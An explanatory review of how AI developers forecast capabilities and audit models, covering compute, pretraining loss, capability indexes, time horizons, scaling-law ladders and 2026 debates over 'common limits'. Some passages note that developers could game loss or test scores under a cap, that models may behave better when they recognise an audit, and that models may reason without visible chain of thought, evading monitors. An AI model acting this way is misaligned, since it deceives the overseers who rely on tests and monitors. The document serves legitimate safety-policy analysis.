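# Standards for forecasting AI capabilities and auditing trained models

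## What capability forecasts and model audits are, and when each is done

A capability forecast is a dated, numerical prediction of how an AI model will perform on stated tests, which the forecaster must record before anyone runs them. A model audit is an examination of a trained model against stated claims or criteria, by people who did not build it or who report separately from those who did. Both help decide whether a developer should keep training a model, use it internally, or release it to the public. Forecasts allow time to prepare safeguards, while audits give outsiders a reason to believe the developer's account of the finished model.

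### How developers make a large model

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that govern its behaviour, to predict what comes next. Post-training is all the training after that, which uses instructions and worked answers, human ratings, and tasks where the model is rewarded for succeeding (reinforcement learning). It turns a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. Developers usually measure scale by compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

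*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, cites a post-training method that drastically improved performance on practical tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the compute of pretraining. When a model is released as a product, it also comes with standing instructions, databases, web access, tools for running code, and scaffolding, which is software that feeds the output of one model into another. These additions can change what the system can do without changing the weights. In the paper's example, a model with no skill at cyberattacks may acquire some because its instructions include the documentation for a hacking program. A statement about a model's abilities is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tools and instructions the model had.

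Developers do not program these abilities into the model, so they do not know in advance what the abilities will be. Compute correlates with overall ability, but Sharkey and colleagues stress that it cannot be used to predict accurately when a particular ability will appear. Some abilities emerge only at large scale, so testing smaller models does not reveal them. Others go unnoticed in a finished model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance.

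Testing only partly reveals what a model can do. A model that breaks into a test server has the skill to do so, but one that fails may lack the skill or may have been tested badly. Results also go out of date quickly. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in a 2025 call for proposals that evaluators can see what models do now but struggle to predict what they will do later.

### Forecast, evaluation and audit

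Suppose a developer is planning a model that may help with cyberattacks, which Shevlane and colleagues describe as the ability to find weaknesses in hardware, software or data, write code to exploit them, and act effectively inside a network without being detected. Before training begins, the developer's forecasters might forecast in writing, with 80 per cent confidence, that the model will solve between 40 and 60 of 100 hacking exercises, using named tools and ten attempts at each. (The numbers are invented.) Once the model exists, a team runs the exercises as an evaluation, which is a defined test with a scoring rule, and counts 71 solved, above the forecast range. An auditor then checks whether the exercises had leaked into the training data, whether the testers worked hard enough to draw out the model's full ability, and whether the result supports the developer's claim that the model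 would be of little use to a real attacker.

The 100 exercises measure what the model can do. Shevlane and colleagues would add alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. For the hacking model, these would check whether it launches attacks that nobody requested. Such tests are harder to build because, according to Sharkey and colleagues, success in any one setting proves a capability, while a claim about inclination needs at least a representative sample of the settings a model may encounter.

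Some writers use "audit" more broadly. Sharkey and colleagues extend it to a developer's security, deployment plans, training designs and governance. They also separate evaluation from compliance auditing, in which the auditor checks conduct against settled rules. They thought compliance auditing was premature in much of AI safety because the rules were still being developed.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) shows how forecasts, thresholds and audits fit together in a worked scenario about cyberattacks. Staff discover a much more effective way of prompting, update their scaling estimates, and project that cyber risk will reach "critical", the top of four levels, within six months, when a new model finishes training. Once leadership accepts the forecast,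 the company must stop developing that model until safeguards can hold the risk at "high" or below. Monthly evaluations then test the model with and without the safeguards, and, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", an outside audit confirms the result before development continues.

A forecast and an evaluation can reach different verdicts on the same threshold, as they did in a case from November 2026. Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress. As Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based that finding on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. In its system card (a published account of a model's test results) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company concluded that this model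 did not meet the threshold, but noted that the assessment was uncertain. Zinner rightly concluded that both can be true, since the filing concerns where the company's research is heading and the card concerns a single model. But a reader who saw only one of them would misunderstand what had been measured.

### The first proposals

Most of this vocabulary took shape in 2023. In May, Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities, proposed building evaluations for extreme risks into decisions about training, release and security. They wanted external audits as one source of evidence but acknowledged that few auditors existed. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that researchers might discover scaling laws that predict dangerous abilities from a model's training data, algorithm and compute. Sharkey and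 colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation, published their framework the same year. Its central recommendation was that any proposal to give an AI system new tools, wider distribution or looser restrictions should trigger an audit.

Companies followed in the autumn. Anthropic (2023) adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, with advice from ARC Evals, the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR. OpenAI's framework came out in December, and the Federation of American Scientists, in *Scaling AI Safely*, judged it structurally similar to the outline that ARC Evals had published. Both companies promised to run tests as effective compute grew, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and OpenAI at every increase of more than twofold. OpenAI also explicitly included forecasting in its framework, because hardening a company's security takes time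 and the warning therefore has to come before the model does. Legal duties have since been added to these voluntary commitments, and OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate framework relating its practices to Californian and EU rules.

### Six points at which a standard can act

Before training, there is no model to test, but the developer has a plan for the compute, data and methods, and it has weaker models, both earlier releases and small experimental ones. Shevlane and colleagues recommend evaluating the weaker models and trying to forecast the results of the planned run. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among its member AI companies, describes a cruder screen, a compute level below which a model can skip the full assessment unless it has some specialised ability. For the hacking model, it is easiest to change course at this stage, by training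 something smaller or altering the data, but the evidence is also weakest. Anthropic promised in 2023 to produce an internal forecast before every training run, including the likelihood that the model would reach the next safety level. It added that these forecasts were "not hard commitments" and served to inform executives and the board.

At checkpoints during training, the developer can test a partly trained model, starting with quick indicators such as short benchmarks (standard tests) and pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting unseen text. A partly trained model has not yet had its post-training, so it may score well below what it could do with a little more work. Anthropic dealt with this by fine-tuning models for the mid-training tests and by leaving a safety margin.

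Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, or roughly the amount that training would have needed without those improvements. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for its tests to trigger a warning at one sixth of the level of real concern. A model that fell just short of the warning at one test would therefore reach 4/6, or about two thirds, of the level of concern by the next, leaving a safety margin of a factor of 1.5. This margin holds only if the tests catch the warning signs and someone can measure effective compute. Sharkey and colleagues doubted that anyone could measure it. They found no agreed metric of algorithmic progress and thought effective compute was impractical as a policy tool.

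After training, testers can examine the model that people will use, or one very close to it. They can also prepare a version that refuses less, so that trained refusals do not hide a dangerous skill. Testers run the 100 hacking exercises at this stage, along with most of the audit. How long the audit takes depends on how close the model is to a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that comparisons with earlier models on automated benchmarks take days. Close study of specific dangerous skills takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if testers find something unexpected.

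A model should have a separate review before internal use, because a company's engineers may work with it well before the public sees it. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model with hacking skills could plant subtle flaws in the company's code. The Frontier Model Forum notes that thieves can also take the weights before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before internal deployment.

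Just before release, the developer knows who it intends to give access to the model, with which tools and behind which safeguards, so evaluators can test the safeguards along with the model. This matters for the hacking case. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack depends on its safeguards and on how the developer tests them. The developer may release the model in steps, to trusted testers first, or hold it back altogether. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Shevlane and colleagues suggested that standards set a minimum period for testing before release, including a minimum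 for outsiders. Without one, a commercial launch date could cut testing short.

The best evidence about a model comes after release, but it also comes latest. Users invent new prompts, outside programmers build better scaffolding, and the developer itself updates the model or connects it to new tools. A sound evaluation can be out of date within months, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time. After release, a developer can still restrict access to a model that runs on its own servers, but not to one whose weights it has published. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to stop supplying new customers if it found that it had underestimated a deployed model.

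### Measurement, process and result

One kind of standard for forecasting and auditing specifies how to measure a capability. For the hacking model, it would specify the exercises, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring, so that two laboratories testing the same model get about the same score. Such standards are needed because developers implement and score benchmarks inconsistently, according to the Frontier Model Forum. But a measurement standard alone doesn't require anyone to act on the score.

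A process standard specifies who must do what, and when. Examples include the 2023 testing intervals and preregistration, in which testers write down their methods and scoring rules before they start. An inspector can check most of these requirements from records. But a developer can complete every step on time using tests too easy or too crude to reveal anything.

A result standard sets the level that a model or its safeguards must reach. In 2023, OpenAI wrote one under which it would release only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and continue developing only those whose risk after safeguards was "high" or below. Rules like this come closest to what the public cares about, but they are of little use without an agreed way to measure whether a model meets them.

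All three must be checkable, meaning that a competent outsider could establish whether the developer complied. This requires a defined quantity, a procedure for obtaining it, a pass rule, and a checker with the skill and access to apply them. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for early signs of autonomous replication (a model copying and sustaining itself) partly met these requirements. The policy used the aggregate success rate on a published list of tasks, put the threshold at 50 per cent, and set a schedule for testing. The checker was the weak point because Anthropic conducted the evaluations itself.

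Not all of OpenAI's cyber levels could be tested. A model reached "medium" if it made attackers substantially more productive at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time they needed, which a controlled trial could measure. "Critical" included the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects, which no finite set of exercises could establish. OpenAI called its levels speculative at the time and expected to refine them.

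Anthropic has since moved away from basing its recommendations for the industry on fixed safety levels. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company concedes that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. This is more honest than setting a precise number with little support, but it gives up the pass rule, and Anthropic acknowledges that parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It prefers to address this by having third parties judge the arguments, which makes the result depend mostly on their judgment.

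Even where the policy defines a quantity, the procedure for measuring it is less developed. For the threshold on automated research, Anthropic explains that doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and the doubled rate would be 81-fold in a year. An auditor could measure the growth in compute, but measuring the growth in efficiency depends on a measure of algorithmic progress, and Sharkey and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure that.

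## Choosing the quantity to forecast

A developer first has to decide which number to forecast. A count of solved hacking exercises would be enough to forecast one skill, but a forecast of general ability needs a measure that covers many skills and remains useful as models improve. The usual candidates are training compute, pretraining loss, a capability index (one score per model, estimated from its results on many tests) and time horizon (the length of task a model can complete). These measures become available at different stages, and a developer can distort each one in a different way.

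### Training compute

Training compute is the only measure a developer knows before training starts, because the developer chooses it. Training an ordinary language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token of training text, where a token is a word or part of one. A hypothetical model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector can check this figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran.

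Compute is a poor guide to ability because methods keep improving. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimated that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 3 × 10²⁴ two years later. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that companies were also turning to "reasoning", where a model in use works through a problem at length before answering. Rules based on pretraining scale overlook those gains.

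A disclosure in December 2026 showed the weakness of counting compute by single training run. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed that most Claude models released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold at which some American laws start to apply. Many had used far less. His colleague Jared Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding that amount in any single run, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Total compute still matters a great deal to such a company, which uses it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore lower its reported figure by moving work out of the run that the rule counts.

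### Pretraining loss

To calculate pretraining loss, a tester runs the model on unseen text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, takes the logarithm, reverses the sign, and averages over all N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity = exp(L)

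Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is their mean, about 0.77, and the perplexity is e raised to the loss, about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

A developer can calculate loss at any checkpoint during pretraining, long before there is an assistant to test. This takes little compute, and loss can still measure improvement after models start scoring 100 per cent on a test. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

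Laboratories' per-token losses are not comparable because each laboratory splits text into tokens differently. Suppose laboratory A's model divides a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, for a total of 190. Laboratory B's model divides the same passage into 350 tokens with an average loss of 0.60, for a total of 210. B's model has the lower loss per token but predicted the passage worse. The notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* also state that changing the vocabulary size alone can lower perplexity.

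The remedy is to divide the total by something both laboratories count the same way, such as characters. If the passage has 1,000 characters, A's loss is 0.190 per character and B's is 0.210. Both laboratories must also use the same passage, which is harder to arrange, since neither should have trained on it.

Even a properly normalised loss averages over many tokens, most of which are easy to predict. A model can improve this average by predicting punctuation and stock phrases more confidently, without getting better at the few tokens that determine whether a proof is correct. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that choosing the model with the lower perplexity does not always yield the more accurate one.

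### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that the whole industry adopt this measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI methods mostly use the intelligence that comes from training a model to compress, or equivalently to predict, a very large body of text. On this view, progress in compression is the main thing to track. He conceded that publishing OpenAI's figures would help its competitors, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

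OpenAI measured 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a level that Pachocki links to fluent conversation and the first ChatGPT. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of 0.904, compared with 0.902 for o3 and 0.876 for GPT-4.5. The loss then fell to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, although they were almost three years apart, and that the new improvement began with GPT-5.3.

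*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Some of this acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured loss. The held-out set is small, the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* partly addresses Ord's objection. It computed losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that these losses correlated strongly.

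Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He admits he does not know what they will be, and that it is possible nobody is testing for them today. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year from GPT-6.2 Astra's level, a released model would enter that range in about five months, in the spring of 2027. He also expects current alignment auditing methods to work less well, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested or trained.

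He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and to have critics attack the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone uses the models. He also proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Further limits would follow the first.

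Davidmanheim noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a per-token limit that ignored this difference would put Anthropic closer to the threshold. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was not hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Both replies are fair, but they mean that the proposal does not yet have a rule for deciding what passes.

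The larger difficulty for a forecaster is predicting a model's abilities from its loss. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after OpenAI had built the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses. Loss can suggest that new abilities will appear without indicating which ones.

### A capability index

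A capability index starts from test results instead. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI built on the work of Ho and colleagues. It addresses the problem that individual benchmarks are useful only for a short time. Each benchmark can only separate models within a narrow range of ability, because models well below that range all score near 0 per cent and models well above it all score near 100 per cent.

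The method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assigns each model one number for capability (C), and each test one number for difficulty (D) and another for slope (a), which governs how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 would score 27 per cent, one at 140 would score 50 per cent, and one at 150 would score 73 per cent. Models at 180 and 190 would score 98 and 99 per cent, scores too close to tell the models apart. But on a harder test with a difficulty of 180 and the same slope, those two models would score 50 and 73 per cent.

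A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The models need not all have been scored on the same tests, as long as enough models share tests. For example, if one model was scored on tests 1 and 2 and another on tests 2 and 3, test 2 connects them. Ho and colleagues combined around 40 benchmarks and 200 models this way, without running any new evaluations.

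The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding ten points to every model and every test would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch explains that a single value therefore means nothing by itself, but that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes the claim about gains. It compares the scale to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, because the intervals come from modelling assumptions.

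The index suits forecasting because its trend has been fairly steady. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Anthropic's own version of the index allows a rough check. It gives OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a score of 149. Adding 14 points a year would have forecast about 171 for November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. The forecast would have been five points too low, or about four months behind. The trend can also reveal a change of pace. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the speed of progress within two to three months.

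An index score is available only late in a model's development, because testers need a model that has been through post-training. It inherits the faults of the benchmarks, which rarely capture the complexity of real work and which developers can train for. A single number can also hide that a model is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at biology. The score depends on who computes it. Epoch gave o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90 per cent interval of 145.3 to 148.5, and Anthropic's score of 149 is just outside that interval. Forecasters should therefore specify the version of the index, the tests in it and the settings under which the model will take them.

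### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and describing three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The table gives the main figures, as 机器之心 reported them. According to Faisal (2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), Kaplan warned that each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the two curves' shapes but not their heights.

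| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 (OpenAI's units) | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 (Anthropic's units) | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
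| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss barely changed, and the three Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern with a smaller rise. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index, so a limit set between their two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. The index scores are not strictly comparable between the two companies, since Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. This does not affect the comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5, which supports the objection on its own.

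In Ivanov's study of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, index scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the open-weight frontier as a whole. If the result carried over to the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. His 95 per cent interval for the share of progress that would continue under such a cap runs from 35 to 75 per cent.

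The second objection is that developers could easily make their losses look worse. Developers normally adjust the weights in smaller steps late in pretraining, which lowers loss, and they could change that schedule. They could also add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. None of these changes need harm the finished product, and customers do not pay for a low loss. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but may be as capable as any other. By contrast, a company can lower its index score only by selling a worse product or misreporting its results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching misreporting.

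This objection applies much more to limits than to forecasts. A developer that uses loss only to plan its next model has every reason to measure it honestly, but may be tempted to inflate it if a high loss would allow it to continue. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most plausible alternatives, although he accepted that deliberately sabotaging it on a given dataset would be trivial. Scores on an index also depend on how testers run the model, so a developer near a limit could lower its score by testing with less effort.

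Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a scoring error in one of them can teach a model to chase points. He offers some evidence that stronger pretrained models behave better. In an automated audit of four models post-trained in the same period, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

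Four models from one company are too few to establish this, and Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit. Falling loss also brings a risk, since OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan acknowledges this but replies that the monitoring models will improve too.

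He would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability index after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved humans remain. Outside evaluators working within the companies would check the results on unreleased models. Together, these measures cover more of what matters than loss does, but they are less exact. Anthropic's threshold for doubling the pace of research shows how hard the last one is to estimate.

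### Time horizon

The evaluation organisation METR (formerly ARC Evals) uses working time, a unit that needs less explanation. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

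Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and the slope of the curve is 0.6 for each doubling of task length. The curve then gives an 80 per cent chance of success on tasks of about 48 minutes. A four-hour horizon therefore does not mean that anyone can safely give the model a four-hour task.

The usual method of estimating AI time horizons assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who assumes that the doubling time from the easier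 range will hold would overestimate later progress.

The method also has a ceiling, because the fit needs tasks that the model fails. If the longest tasks take people 20 hours and a model solves 70 per cent of them, the 50 per cent point lies beyond every task in the set, and its position depends on the assumed slope. It is about 53 hours with a slope of 0.6 and about 87 hours with a slope of 0.4. Adding longer tasks is expensive, because someone has to spend several days on each one to time it.

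In June, METR (2026) tried but failed to set a quick upper bound on the capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview (released in April 2026), and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set an upper bound by testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions.

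METR then relied more on what the developer told it. For Mythos 5.1, in September, METR (2026) drew mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and ran only a few tests itself. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Its main evidence was a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, together with more information from Anthropic. An outsider cannot recompute these judgements the way they could a time horizon, though the judgements may well be sound. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

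Some forecasters avoid the ceiling by converting index scores into hours. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such conversions with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. We should expect some gap, because benchmark tasks are tidier than office work. But the conversion also extrapolates an old relationship far beyond the range in which it was observed. A forecast in converted hours should therefore not count as a forecast of what a model will do at work.

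### What to write down

For now, a developer does best to forecast both loss and a capability index. Before training, it might predict, to use invented numbers, a loss between 0.19 and 0.20 per character on a sealed set of text and a score between 184 and 192 on a named version of the index. The developer can check the loss forecast at the end of pretraining, while there is still time to change plans. If the loss falls within its range but the index score does not, the mistake concerned post-training or the link between loss and test scores, and the developer can correct that part of the method. Compute belongs in the record as an input. A time horizon is worth adding only if the test set still contains enough tasks that the model is likely to fail.

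## Forecasting test scores from smaller training runs

Developers usually forecast a large model's loss and test scores by training a series of small models with the recipe planned for the large one, measuring how they improve as compute grows, and extending the trend. Researchers call such a trend a scaling law. Scaling laws have a good record of predicting pretraining loss but often fail to predict test scores, which matter more to a decision about safety. Most of the evidence comes from pretrained models, so gains from reinforcement learning need a separate forecast.

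### The two-step method

The developer starts by training a ladder, a set of models that share their architecture, data and training method and differ only in scale. For Llama 3, Meta's ladder covered compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and models with between 40 million and 16 billion weights. The same compute can train a large model on less text or a small model on more, so Meta tried several sizes at each budget and estimated the best one (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

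The developer then fits a curve to the losses:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the part of the loss that more compute can remove, and α determines how quickly it shrinks. With α = 0.15, ten times the compute leaves 71 per cent of this part, and a hundred times leaves 50 per cent. A longer version has separate terms for the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

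L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This version is useful when the large model will see more text per weight than the models in the ladder did.

In the second step, the developer plots each model's test score against its loss and fits a second curve, which is usually S-shaped because scores start near the guessing rate and level off near 100 per cent. The loss can be an average over general text or, as in Meta's method, the loss on the correct answers to the test. Older models can supply extra points. Meta added its Llama 2 models, some of which had used more compute than any model in the ladder. To forecast a score, the developer uses the first curve to predict the loss at the planned compute, then the second to convert that loss into a score.

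The forecast also needs an interval, which the developer can estimate with a backtest. To run one, the developer sets aside the largest models in the ladder, forecasts their scores from the smaller ones, and records the errors. The developer then saves the ladder's results, both curves, the forecast, the interval, and the date in a forecast file, which a reviewer can later compare with the finished model.

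### A worked example

Suppose a developer has trained models with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP and plans one with 10²³. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) With C in units of 10²⁰ FLOP, the fitted curves are:

Loss = 1.70 + 0.90 × C^(−0.15)

Accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(10 × (loss − 2.15)))

| C | Model | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ladder | 2.600 | 1% |
| 10 | Ladder | 2.337 | 13% |
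| 100 | Ladder | 2.151 | 50% |
| 1,000 | Planned | 2.019 | 79% |

If the planned model's loss is 0.03 (1.5 per cent) higher than forecast, its accuracy will be 73 per cent; if the loss is lower by the same amount, its accuracy will be 83 per cent. The same error would have a larger effect in the middle of the S-shaped curve, where it would move a forecast of 50 per cent by about 7 points either way.

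Errors of this size are easy to make. The curve 1.80 + 0.80 × C^(−0.175) matches all three ladder losses to within 0.007, but it gives the planned model a loss of 2.04 and an accuracy of 75 per cent. If the measurements were slightly noisy, the developer could not tell from these losses which curve was right.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found the same problem in four published ladders, including Llama 3's. They searched for curves that fitted each ladder at least as well as the one from the standard fitting procedure, and compared the curves' predictions at 300 times the ladder's largest compute. The predictions of how much compute a developer would need to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. In the worked example, a 14-fold difference centred on the planned budget would widen the forecast to between 65 and 87 per cent. Mlodozeniec and Frei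 also wrote an algorithm that finds the highest and lowest predictions among all the near-best curves. A developer should report that range along with its preferred curve.

The interval must also allow for chance in the test itself. On a test with 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 79 per cent will score within 8 points of it about 95 per cent of the time. Suppose the loss forecast is within 0.03 of the actual loss, also about 95 per cent of the time, which adds about 5 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the combined margin is √(5² + 8²), or about 9 points. The developer would then write down an interval from 70 to 88 per cent, which still assumes that the second curve is exactly right.

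### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

The best-known forecasts of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after training started, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code by fitting a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction used no results from the GPT-4 run and was very accurate. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute GPT-4 used, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit.

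OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. It fitted the average logarithm of the pass rate directly to compute, using models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered the predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reported that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

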